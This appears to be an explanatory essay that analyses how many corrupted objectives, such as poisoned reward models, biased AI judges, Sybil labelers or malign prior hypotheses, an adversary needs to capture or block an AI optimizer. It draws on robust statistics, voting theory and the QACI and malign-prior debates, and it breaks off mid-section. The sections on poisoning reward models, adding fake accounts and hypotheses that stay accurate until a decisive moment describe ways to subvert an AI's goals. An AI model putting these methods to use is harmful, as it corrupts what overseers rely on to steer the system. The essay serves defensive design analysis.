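# How many corrupted objectives it takes to capture an optimizer

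## What does it mean to capture an optimizer through its objectives?

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of options and picks the one with the highest score. An objective is a function that assigns a score to every option. A designer who doesn't trust any single objective to capture what an AI system should pursue can have the optimizer use the combined scores of several, in the hope that a few bad objectives will do little damage among many good ones. How well this works depends on how many of the objectives an adversary must control before the optimizer picks what the adversary wants. Little has been published directly on that number. The most closely related fields are voting theory and robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay useful when some of the data are bad.

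The optimizer has n candidate objectives, called *sources*. Source i gives option x the score sᵢ(x). An *aggregator* A combines an option's n scores into one, A(s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)), and the optimizer picks the x with the highest combined score. The mean, median and minimum are all aggregators.

*Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement, which is familiar from voting theory. In these elections, n voters grade every candidate, a function combines each candidate's grades into one, and the candidate with the highest combined grade wins. The election is range voting if the function is the mean and majority judgment if it is the median. In both, a candidate's combined grade depends only on that candidate's own grades. When objectives are combined this way, a corrupted source cannot lower a good plan's combined score through the score it gives a bad plan. It has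 to lower the good plan's score and raise the bad plan's score separately.

### The adversary

Statisticians describe bad data in several ways, and the choice matters when the data points are few. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each data point comes from a good distribution X with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution N with probability ε. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that Huber's adversary chooses N without seeing the good data and can add bad points but not remove good ones. Their survey uses a stronger adversary, which inspects all n good samples and replaces up to εn of them with any points it chooses. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) adopts the same model and adds that it also covers cases with no attacker, where the data come from a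 slightly different distribution than the analyst assumed.

The strong model suits objectives better, because a handful of sources is not a large random sample. Under Huber's mixture, the number of corrupted sources is random. With five sources and ε = 0.2, none are corrupted in about 33% of draws (0.8⁵), and three or more are corrupted in about 6%. A designer would rather know what happens when exactly one, two or three sources are corrupted.

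The adversary knows the options, the aggregator and every honest score. It picks m of the n sources and replaces their scores on every option at will. The contamination fraction ε is m/n. The adversary cannot change the aggregator, the list of options or the other sources. This setup is pessimistic, since someone who poisons the training data of one reward model (a network that learns to predict human ratings) may know nothing about the others. But a guarantee against this strong adversary also covers every weaker one, including plain malfunction in up to m sources. The setup also does not require the honest data to be independent draws from one distribution, as statisticians usually assume. Honest sources may err and disagree with each other.

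### The breakdown point

The classical measure of tolerance to corruption is the breakdown point. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for sequences of estimators as the sample size grows without limit. Donoho and Huber gave a finite-sample version in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005) restate in *Breakdown and Groups*. In this version, the breakdown point for a sample of n numbers is k/n, where k is the smallest number of values an adversary must alter to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

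For the mean, k is 1. Changing a single number by L moves the mean by L/n, and nothing limits L.

The trimmed mean drops the t highest and the t lowest of n numbers and averages the rest. If the adversary alters at most t numbers, everything that survives the trimming lies within the range of the unaltered numbers. An altered number above that range could survive only if the t numbers dropped from the top were also above it, which would require t + 1 altered numbers. The same argument works at the bottom. If the adversary alters t + 1 numbers and raises them all, one of them survives and can pull the average as high as the adversary likes. The breakdown point is therefore (t + 1)/n, the value that *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives.

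For odd n, the median is the trimmed mean with t = (n − 1)/2, which leaves only the middle number. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives the general formula for the median's breakdown point, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

| Rule | Breakdown point | With five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 1 | 2/n | 2/5 |
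| Median | ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, about 1/2 | 3/5 |

A rule can have a high breakdown point and still be useless. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a constant estimator has a breakdown point of 1. An aggregator that gave every option a 5 whatever the sources reported would have the same breakdown point, but its scores would be no help in choosing between options. Davies and Gather therefore think breakdown points are worth comparing only among rules whose output shifts along with the data when all the data shift.

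### Why a stable score does not mean a safe choice

The table's counts, one corrupted source for a mean of five and three for a median, don't establish how many it takes to capture an optimizer. This is clearest when scores have limits. Suppose every source must score between 0 and 10. One corrupted source can then move a mean of five by at most 2 points, and all five together can move it by at most 10. Because the mean stays finite, it never breaks down by the classical definition, even when the adversary controls every source.

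Statisticians have also met this problem. Davies and Gather observe that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can yield a breakdown point of 1. In their deliberately simple example, an ordinary least-squares estimate is forced to lie between −n and n, so no contamination can send it to infinity. One repair is to count an estimate as broken when it reaches the edge of its permitted range, though *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions a debate over whether reaching the edge should count. This repair is too lenient for an optimizer, because a harmful plan can win without a combined score of 10 if it scores higher than its rivals.

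The deeper problem is that the optimizer picks the maximum, so a small change in scores can change its choice completely. If two options have combined scores of 6.9 and 6.8, lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reverses the choice. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) notes that policies built on choosing the maximum can be discontinuous at ties, and *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that near a tie an arbitrarily small change in scores can flip the selection.

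Scores can also break down without changing the optimizer's choice, so neither event implies the other. If scores have no limits, a corrupted source can add a million to every option's score. Every mean then rises sharply, which is breakdown in the textbook sense, but the optimizer chooses the same option as before.

A version of this problem arises with rankings, because the distance between two rankings of the same items has a maximum. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) studies the consensus ranking, a single ranking that summarizes many. It replaces the single breakdown point with a function that gives, for each distance δ, the smallest corruption that moves the consensus by at least δ. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution of rankings was enough to reverse more than half of the item pairs in the consensus.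 In another, almost all of the distribution was on two rankings that differed only in the order of one pair of neighboring items, and a small attack could still decide the order of that pair.

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) work with a finite number of votes, convert each vote into a list of numbers, and average the lists. The consensus ranking cannot change while corruption keeps the average within a certain distance of its original value, which they call the stability radius. Corruption that moves the average further can change the ranking a lot at once. In simulations with 3,000 agents and seven alternatives, where the corrupted agents reported the true order backwards, both voting rules tested withstood far more corruption than the radius guarantees. The safe number of corrupted votes thus depends on both the voting rule and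 how far apart the options are, a distance the breakdown point does not measure.

Hampel (2005), who invented the concept, wrote in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that "different needs require different definitions". Under his original definition, an estimate breaks down when it can escape from a limited region smaller than the full range of values. He had correlations in mind, which always lie between −1 and 1. For an optimizer, the natural region is a set of acceptable options.

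### Capture and blocking

An adversary *captures* an optimizer by getting it to choose an option that the honest sources rate as unacceptable. The capture threshold is the smallest number of corrupted sources that makes this possible. An adversary *blocks* an optimizer by stopping it from choosing any option that the honest sources rate as good, and the blocking threshold is the smallest number of corrupted sources that makes this possible.

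The two differ when some option is neither good nor unacceptable. Usually that is the *default option*, a fixed fallback such as doing nothing, whose score no source can change. A blocked optimizer that falls back on its default has wasted the designer's effort, and inaction may be harmful in an emergency, but the optimizer has not carried out the adversary's plan. In the simplest case, an option is good if every honest source scores it above the default, and unacceptable if every honest source scores it below. Where honest sources disagree, the designer needs a further convention, and the thresholds will depend on it.

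Any attack that captures the optimizer also blocks it, because an optimizer that has chosen an unacceptable option has not chosen a good one. The blocking threshold is therefore never higher than the capture threshold. An aggregator might have a low blocking threshold and a high capture threshold, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the default is.

Research on elections has a close parallel. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) separates three goals for someone who tampers with votes: making a favored candidate win, making a disfavored candidate lose, and changing the winner to anyone else. Capture resembles the first goal, except that the winner can be any unacceptable option. Blocking resembles the second, except that every good option has to lose. Changing the winner is easier than either. The smallest number of voters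 who can do it is the margin of victory. If the honest winner is a good option, this margin is at most the blocking threshold, and it can be much smaller because replacing one good plan with another changes the winner but harms nobody.

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* studies a close version of the capture question, whether a briber can make a given candidate win by changing the preference lists of at most k voters. It also distinguishes making the candidate *a* winner from making it the *unique* winner. This matters only when there is a tie, and a cautious designer counts a tie as a win for the adversary.

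Xia's main theorem describes how many votes a tamperer must change in a large election. It assumes a fixed number of candidates and n votes drawn independently from one distribution. As n grows, for almost all common voting rules, the number of changed votes needed falls, with probability close to 1, into one of four classes: zero, on the order of √n, on the order of n, or infinite because no number suffices. The √n class typically arises when two candidates are level on average and only chance separates them. With a million voters, it means changing roughly a thousand votes, or 0.1%. A large panel of sources therefore gives little protection when the options are nearly tied. The theorem is about large elections, though, so it may not apply to a designer who has only five sources.

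### A running example

Five sources score three options from 0 to 10. When honest, all five rank the good plan first, the default second and the harmful plan last.

| Option | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Any source once corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Default | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful plan | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

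The adversary takes over source 5, then source 4 as well, then source 3. Each time, the scores in the last column replace the honest ones. The 0 for the default has an effect only if the designer lets the sources score the default like any other option. A fixed default stays at 5 whatever a corrupted source reports. Whether the default is scored or fixed can decide which option wins.

An adversary trying to capture the optimizer with a given set of corrupted sources can do no better than have each one give the harmful plan 10 and its rivals 0, the highest and lowest scores allowed. This holds for any aggregator under which a higher score from one source never lowers an option's combined score, such as the mean, the median, the trimmed mean or the minimum. Under these aggregators, the attack raises the harmful plan's combined score as far as those sources can and lowers its rivals' scores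 as far as they can.

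## Where do many candidate objectives come from, and why might some be corrupted?

The five sources in the running example could be guesses about what one person would want, trained reward models, or human raters. Each kind faces a different adversary, and the designer is much more likely to find out how many sources are corrupted with some kinds than with others.

### Utility functions from simulated people

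QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is a speculative proposal by the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake for giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, builds it up roughly like this:

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a user stores a large random file on a computer, reads it, and has about a week to write an answer in another file.
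2. The AI's goal refers to what the user *would* have answered if the first file had contained a question, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
3. This hypothetical user can pass notes to further hypothetical copies, each with another week to think, until one of them returns a formula that gives every action a score between 0 and 1.
4. The AI can't be certain which possible universe contains it, or where in that universe the files are. It therefore has many hypotheses, each with a probability, and different hypotheses can yield different formulas.
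5. The AI averages the formulas' scores for each action, weighted by probability, and outputs the action with the highest average it can find.

Action a gets the score u(a) = Σₕ μ(h)·uₕ(a), where μ(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and uₕ is the formula that the user would return if h were true. Each uₕ is one source, with weight μ(h). The design does not require an average. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, also consider a bargaining rule called Rose, which might make it harder for scoring functions to threaten each other.

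A hypothesis can point to the wrong answer file in two ways. In what Leake calls a "naive" error, it picks out a random stretch of data that happens to look like an answer. Leake hopes these errors will have little effect on the average. In an "adversarial" error, it picks out data that someone planted. An AI launched later, on Earth or elsewhere, could fill its surroundings with files that look like the user's answer but contain a formula serving its own goals. The design defends against this with a hard-to-forge signature on the real answer and a rule that accepts only the matches closest in time to the question, but Leake still considers adversarial errors "tougher".

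The LessWrong user strawberry calm supposed that 5% of the probability lies on malign hypotheses, those under which the answer comes from minds with goals of their own. Strawberry calm considered 5% conservative but did not calculate it. A coalition of malign agents would then influence the average, and so the action that maximizes it. Strawberry calm thought it might be safer to draw one hypothesis at random and maximize its function alone, but wasn't sure. Here the adversary controls uₕ for every malign h, and ε is the total probability of the malign hypotheses.

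### Why some hypotheses might be malign

The 5% figure relies on an argument the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2016 blog post about the Solomonoff prior, an idealized way to assign a probability to any string of data. The prior gives every possible computer program of ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. Running time doesn't matter, so a short program that runs for trillions of years has more weight than a longer one that finishes immediately.

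*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes how predictions made with the Solomonoff prior could be manipulated. A short program can specify the physics of an entire universe, and some of those universes evolve intelligent life. The inhabitants may work out that their behavior affects what the program prints, and therefore affects anyone elsewhere who uses the prior to make predictions. If they want to influence that person, they can simulate the person's surroundings and print accurate predictions, so that their program keeps its weight in the person's predictions. When an important decision comes up, they print whatever serves their goals.

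Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life, based on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. The plausible range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Someone who uses the prior for an important decision has observed at least a million bytes of information, so any program that predicts those observations well must be long anyway, and specifying the alien universe adds little to its length. Xu concludes that aliens quite likely control "a non-trivial fraction" of the prior in such cases, but doesn't say how large.

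The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, doubts that the aliens could carry this out. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could influence the exact prior, but they wouldn't understand it well enough to steer it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but that predictor would favor fast programs, and a program that has to run a universe before printing anything is too slow to influence it. A commenter replied that influence takes much less than a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government.

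In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously because the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for any real predictor running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. For the argument to work, though, the aliens' universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the details of the prior matter little, since a more general argument leads to the same worry.

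Malign hypotheses would also belong to many different civilizations, so their influence might cancel out, whereas a worst-case analysis puts all the corrupted sources under one adversary. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Xu adds that even 100 equally influential civilizations with different goals could each intervene with 1% probability, which would give each a hundredth of the resources on average without conflict.

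None of this lets a designer measure ε. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* proposes the name "metacosmology" for a hypothetical field that would study which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life and how the goals of that life are distributed. Without results from such a field, any figure for ε, including 5%, is an assumption.

### Reward models and AI judges

Learned reward models are a much more ordinary source. A developer trains one on people's choices between pairs of AI outputs, and it can then score outputs that nobody has rated. Training several reward models, from different random starting points or on different data, produces several sources. A panel of AI judges, which are language models that score outputs by following written instructions, is also a set of sources.

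An adversary who works at the company that supplies a reward model, or who breaks into it, may be able to set the model's scores at will. This is the strong adversary assumed so far. The designer then has to count suppliers as well as models. If two suppliers provide five reward models each, one break-in can corrupt half of the ten.

Poisoning training data gives the adversary less precise control, and the share of bad data can be very different from the share of corrupted sources. If someone slips 1,000 false comparisons into a pool of 100,000, only 1% of the data is bad, but five reward models trained on that pool could all be corrupted. If the designer splits the pool into five parts and trains one model on each, an adversary who can reach only one part can corrupt at most one model, though access to every part might still let them corrupt all five.

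An objective can be wrong without an adversary. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect reward functions in a wide range of environments and found that, past a certain point, further optimization often made performance on the true goal worse. Every learned reward model is imperfect, so modest errors can't be enough to make a source corrupted. A malfunctioning model counts as corrupted when the designer can't bound how wrong its scores might be.

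The designer knows how many models there are and who made them, but usually not how many are corrupted, because a tampered model can score normally on every test the designer runs. In a panel of five, the corrupted fraction ε must be a multiple of 20%, so in practice the designer chooses how many failures the panel should withstand, for example one compromised supplier.

### Human labelers with an agenda

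With human labelers, each source is one person's ratings. Many developers combine these only implicitly, by training one reward model on everyone's ratings, so someone who rates twice as many outputs has roughly twice the influence. An adversary controls their own ratings, those of anyone they can pay or persuade, and those of any extra accounts they can open.

Labelers with an agenda needn't be hostile. Someone who thinks two plans deserve a 6 and a 4 might report 10 and 0 to pull the result toward their own view. Others might rate everything fairly except outputs about one company or political party, and these labelers are hard to spot.

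Of the three origins, this one gives a designer the best chance of estimating ε. If 5% of a large pool of labelers had an agenda, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A designer who investigates 60 randomly chosen labelers and finds nothing therefore has fairly good evidence that the share is below 5%. But this works only if the investigation would reliably uncover an agenda. Mixing in outputs with known answers catches careless labelers, but not someone who lies about a single topic. The estimate also goes out of date as new labelers join.

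### Fake sources and unequal weights

If joining is easy, an adversary can add new sources instead of corrupting existing ones. Suppose 5 of 100 labelers are corrupted and the adversary opens 90 fake accounts. It then controls 95 of 190 labelers, exactly half. At a dollar per account, this costs $90. In general, an adversary with m of n sources reaches half by adding k = n − 2m more, since (m + k)/(n + k) = 1/2. A starting share such as 5% therefore limits the adversary's influence only if the designer controls who can join, or if joining is expensive.

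If the designer verifies people's identities and gives each person a total weight of 1 to split among their accounts, nobody gains influence by opening more accounts. Corruption should then be measured as a share of the total weight, which can differ greatly from the share of sources. If one of five sources has weight 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, an adversary who corrupts the first controls 20% of the sources but 60% of the weight. Similarly, in QACI's average, a hundred malign hypotheses with a combined probability of 5% have no more influence than a single one with 5%.

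Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes at length, argues that the Solomonoff prior doesn't protect against duplicates, even though its weights add up to at most 1. Suppose an alien civilization with the same laws of physics as ours runs a trillion physical simulations of our planet. A program that picks out the real planet must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions of our universe and the planet's location. A program that picks out one simulation must specify the same laws, the starting conditions of the aliens' universe and the simulation's location. The two programs are about equally long, so they have about equal weight, but there are a trillion simulations and only one real planet. Unless civilizations that run such simulations are extremely rare, ε is then close to 1.

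Wyeth replies that a full description of a simulation must also specify when the aliens intervene. Each important moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the hypothesis, so the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. This could take many years, though, and the aliens might have some influence until then.

The size of the scores can also act as a weight. *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011) discusses an AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's happiness. A bug that made one ordinary person register as enormously happy would let that person's term dominate the sum. In the comments, jimrandomh describes this as one broken function taking over "by rescaling itself". Another commenter, Will_Sawin, defends weighted sums, arguing that any other rule will sometimes rank a different gamble best than its components do. To guard against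 broken components, Will_Sawin suggests leaving moderate scores unchanged and shrinking extreme ones toward zero.

Fixed limits, such as 0 to 10 in the running example or 0 to 1 in QACI, prevent a total takeover of this kind, but they don't give every source equal influence. In a mean, a source that uses the whole range from 0 to 10 has five times the influence of one that stays between 4 and 6.

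### Is a mixture safer than one objective?

Even without an adversary, combining objectives may protect the designer less than it seems to. Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, considers an AI that is uncertain which utility function is right and maximizes the probability-weighted average of the candidates. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. Demski asks why, if this makes it dangerous to optimize one roughly correct function, it would be safe to optimize an average of several, which is just another roughly correct function. The average rewards hedging only weakly, so the optimizer will still do something terrible according to one function if many others gain moderately.

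By Demski's rough analysis, the true function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. Demski doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is short when scores run from 0 to 1. If the true function has weight p, an option that it scores 0 and every other function scores 1 averages 1 − p, and an option with the opposite scores averages p. If p is above 1/2, no option with a true score of 0 can beat one with a true score of 1. If p is below 1/2, the first option wins, although it is worthless. This can happen even if none of the other functions is malicious, as long as they all give a high score to an option that the true function scores 0.

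This is a worst case. As Demski notes, functions that seem plausible usually overlap a good deal with the true one. Stuart Armstrong, whose defense of averaging had prompted the essay, replied that the figure of one half holds only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when some key ingredient is missing, the optimizer will probably avoid sacrificing that ingredient. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help, but pointed out that uncertainty alone doesn't push an AI toward compromise. For example, if an AI thinks its goal is equally likely to be paperclips or staples, and an object that works as both is inefficient to make, it will make only whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make.

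Another commenter argued that such an AI would ask its overseer for clarification. An AI that is unsure which of many utility functions is right has a lot to gain from information, so it would keep asking until the remaining functions agreed or further questions couldn't distinguish them. If even one plausible function rated a plan very low, it would be worth asking about the plan before carrying it out.

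Demski answered that the questions would have to stop somewhere. The AI can't use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences, and the available evidence may not be able to separate the remaining functions. The AI would then optimize the mixture of those functions as hard as it could. The best-scoring plans might well be unlike anything the overseer had given feedback on, which is where the functions disagree most. Some functions would score those plans very low, but the others would outweigh them. The commenter was inclined to say that a well-calibrated AI with no more questions to ask should maximize expected utility. Demski didn't claim that this was wrong, only that the case for it wasn't clear. The *AISC team report* (2023) agrees with Demski, because the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data, so the AI has to rely on prior beliefs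 that are notoriously hard to specify.

Clarifying questions would help even less against the kind of malign hypothesis Xu describes. It predicts correctly until an important decision arrives, so it would match the overseer's answer to every earlier question and keep its weight.

Demski also mentioned multiplying the functions' scores instead of adding them, with each score raised to the power of its weight. If any function gives an option a score of 0, the option's total is also 0, so the AI never gains by sacrificing one function completely. But this also gives every source a veto, so a single corrupted source, however small its weight, could block every good option by scoring it 0.

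## How many corrupted sources capture an average?

Averaging the sources' scores gives no single source a veto. Alignment researchers often cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi as a reason to combine people's preferences this way.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It assumes that the preferences of each member of a group, and of the group itself, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions. Someone whose preferences meet them behaves as if they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility (the average over its outcomes, weighted by probability). The theorem also assumes the Pareto condition, which says that the group never goes against its members when they all agree. The group's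 utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, U(x) = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(x) + b, where b is a constant. With equal weights, this ranks options exactly as the mean does.

The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that combines everyone's utility functions. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.) The theorem's Pareto condition requires the AI to prefer A to B whenever every person does. If there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees, an AI that meets the axioms but maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of those utility functions will sometimes prefer an option that everyone considers worse.

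The median shows how this can happen. Suppose source 1 scores outcome A at 10 and outcomes B and C at 0, source 2 gives the 10 to B instead, and source 3 gives it to C. All three score outcome D at 1. A lottery with equal chances of A, B and C has an expected score of about 3.3 from each source, so every source ranks it above D. But A, B and C each have a median score of 0 and D has a median of 1, so an optimizer that maximizes the expected median picks D, while one that maximizes the expected mean chooses the lottery over D.

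Nascimento (2025) showed in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a rule never scores an option more than ε above another that every source considers at least as good, the rule stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum. This ε is unrelated to the contamination fraction. A rule that strays further than ε/2 from every weighted sum must therefore override the sources' unanimous view by more than ε for some pair of options.

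The theorem fails if the members disagree about how likely the outcomes are, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. A designer can avoid this by having the sources score only outcomes and letting the optimizer supply the probabilities. The paper also uses a weaker Pareto condition, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Weights can then be negative. For example, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A designer who knew which source was corrupted could likewise give it a negative weight, though removing it would be simpler.

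*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept a weighted sum as the ideal may often do better with other rules in practice. Corruption is one reason, because the theorem takes the utility functions as given and the Pareto condition stops applying as soon as one corrupted source disagrees with the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that it tacitly assumed a fixed set of people with fixed preferences, which left an AI built on it vulnerable to attacks that create, destroy or modify people.

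### The capture threshold

If scores have no limits, one corrupted source is enough to capture a mean. Suppose the honest sources together give their favorite option 500 more points than they give the adversary's target. If the corrupted source gives the target 501 points and everything else 0, the target wins by one point.

Limits on the scores help, and a few lines of algebra show how much. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let the adversary control m of the n sources. Among the honest sources, the favorite option has an average score of b and the target has an average of a. The corrupted sources give the target 1 and everything else 0. The totals are then:

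- target: (n − m)a + m
- favorite: (n − m)b

On average, the honest sources prefer their favorite to the target by g = b − a. The target wins if m/(n − m) is greater than g. No other option can then beat it, because every other option also gets 0 from the corrupted sources, and its average score from the honest ones is no higher than the favorite's. The adversary therefore needs a contamination fraction ε = m/n greater than g/(1 + g).

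The threshold is one half only when g = 1, meaning every honest source gives its favorite the highest possible score and the target the lowest. When g is 0.5, the threshold is a third, so it takes 34 sources out of 100. When g is 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, so it takes 10, and when g is 0.01, a single source is enough. Averaging so protects best against the plans that honest sources consider worst. An adversary who would be happy with any of several unacceptable plans will choose the one with the smallest g.

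In QACI's average, where scores also run from 0 to 1, malign hypotheses with 5% of the probability would win whenever g was below 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. This might happen often, because if the scale has to cover outcomes from human extinction to a flourishing galaxy, most pairs of everyday actions may have scores much closer together than that.

In the running example, the mean withstands one corrupted source but not two:

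| Corrupted sources | Good plan | Harmful plan | Default, if scored | Winner if sources score the default | Winner if the default is fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 | Good plan | Good plan |
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Good plan | Good plan |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | Harmful plan | Default |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | Harmful plan | Harmful plan |

With a fixed default, two corrupted sources can only block the optimizer, and capturing it takes three. The target must now score higher than the default as well as the favorite, so the corrupted fraction ε must be greater than (d − a)/(1 − a), where d is the default's score and a is the target's average score from the honest sources. If d is 0.5 and a is 0.1, more than about 44% of the sources must be corrupted, however small g is.

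Letting the sources score the default also makes blocking easier. If a single corrupted source gives the default 10 and the good plan 0, the default's mean rises to 6.0, above the good plan's 5.6.

### The choice of scale

These calculations assume that a score of 7 means the same thing from every source, but utility functions have no common scale. Multiplying one by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't specify the weights. When a commenter on the LessWrong post raised the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, the reply was that the AI could multiply the monster's utility function by a small number, but someone would still have to choose that number.

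An adversary who could choose how to put the sources on a common scale could decide the outcome without corrupting any of them. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider two ethical theories, one that values total wellbeing and one that values average wellbeing. One way to compare them is to assume that they agree about how much is at stake in a world with only one person. The total theory then settles almost every real decision, because one person's gain barely changes the average in a world of billions. If the two theories instead agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory settles almost every decision.

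Rescaling can also undo the protection that limits provide. Suppose the designer rescales every source so that doing nothing scores 0 and some modest improvement scores 1. A corrupted source can score the improvement only 0.001 above doing nothing and the target 10 above it. After rescaling, the target scores 10,000.

Range normalization avoids this by giving each source's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from Harsanyi's theorem and further axioms, including one that treats all individuals alike. Relaxing different axioms gives two versions, one scaled by only the options currently available and the other by all possible options.

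They illustrate the difference with a case about five kindergarten children. Option x gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only x and y set the scale, every child scores one of them 0 and the other 1, and x wins four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing, and y wins.

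In the running example, range normalization helps the designer. All five honest sources rate the good plan highest and the harmful plan lowest, so g rises to 1, and capture takes three corrupted sources instead of two. But the benefit depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose scores have no limits before normalization, and the list also contains a catastrophe that honest sources score −1,000. The good plan's lead over the harmful plan, about 6 points, is then 0.6% of the range, and one corrupted source in 100 is enough. An adversary who could add such an option to the list would weaken every honest source at once.

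### Fanatical moral theories

Philosophers face a version of this problem when they study moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. A popular answer is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each action by every theory, weighting the scores by one's credence (degree of belief) in each theory, and picking the action with the highest total. This is a weighted mean in which the theories are the sources. Its best-known weakness is *fanaticism*, where a theory with very low credence dominates the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

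Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms in time. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, and the right room contains one person in plain view. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, even though the theory it considers 99% likely favors the left.

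They also prove that, whatever the original theories and actions, someone could add new theories that determine the final ranking on their own, however small their combined credence. This is like one source capturing an unlimited mean, except that the corrupted share is measured by credence instead of by the number of sources.

Infinite stakes make the problem worse. If a theory holds that lying is infinitely wrong, any credence in it rules out lying. But another theory, however unlikely, may hold that the same lie is infinitely right, which makes the expected score of lying undefined. If every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, the method can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, for example if going to church has a tiny chance of leading to an infinitely good heaven. They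 expect any solution there to work for moral theories too.

Limiting the scores of every theory would stop fanaticism, but Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that some plausible theories have no limits. If each happy life adds as much value as the last, for instance, there is no best possible world. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously can't assume that all such theories are false. An AI's designer is freer to impose limits, but doing so will distort the scores of any honest source whose preferences are unlimited.

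Baker also points out that any theory has "amplified" versions, which rank everything the same way for the same reasons but multiply all the stakes. Little except intuition counts against even the most extreme versions. A designer would have a similar problem detecting a corrupted source that ranks every test option as the honest sources do but assigns stakes a million times higher. If there is no correct scale for comparison, the higher stakes alone don't prove that the source is corrupted.

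### Normalizing by variance

MacAskill and colleagues propose normalization for theories that have no common scale. They want theories with equal credence to have "equal say", and they don't think range normalization achieves this.

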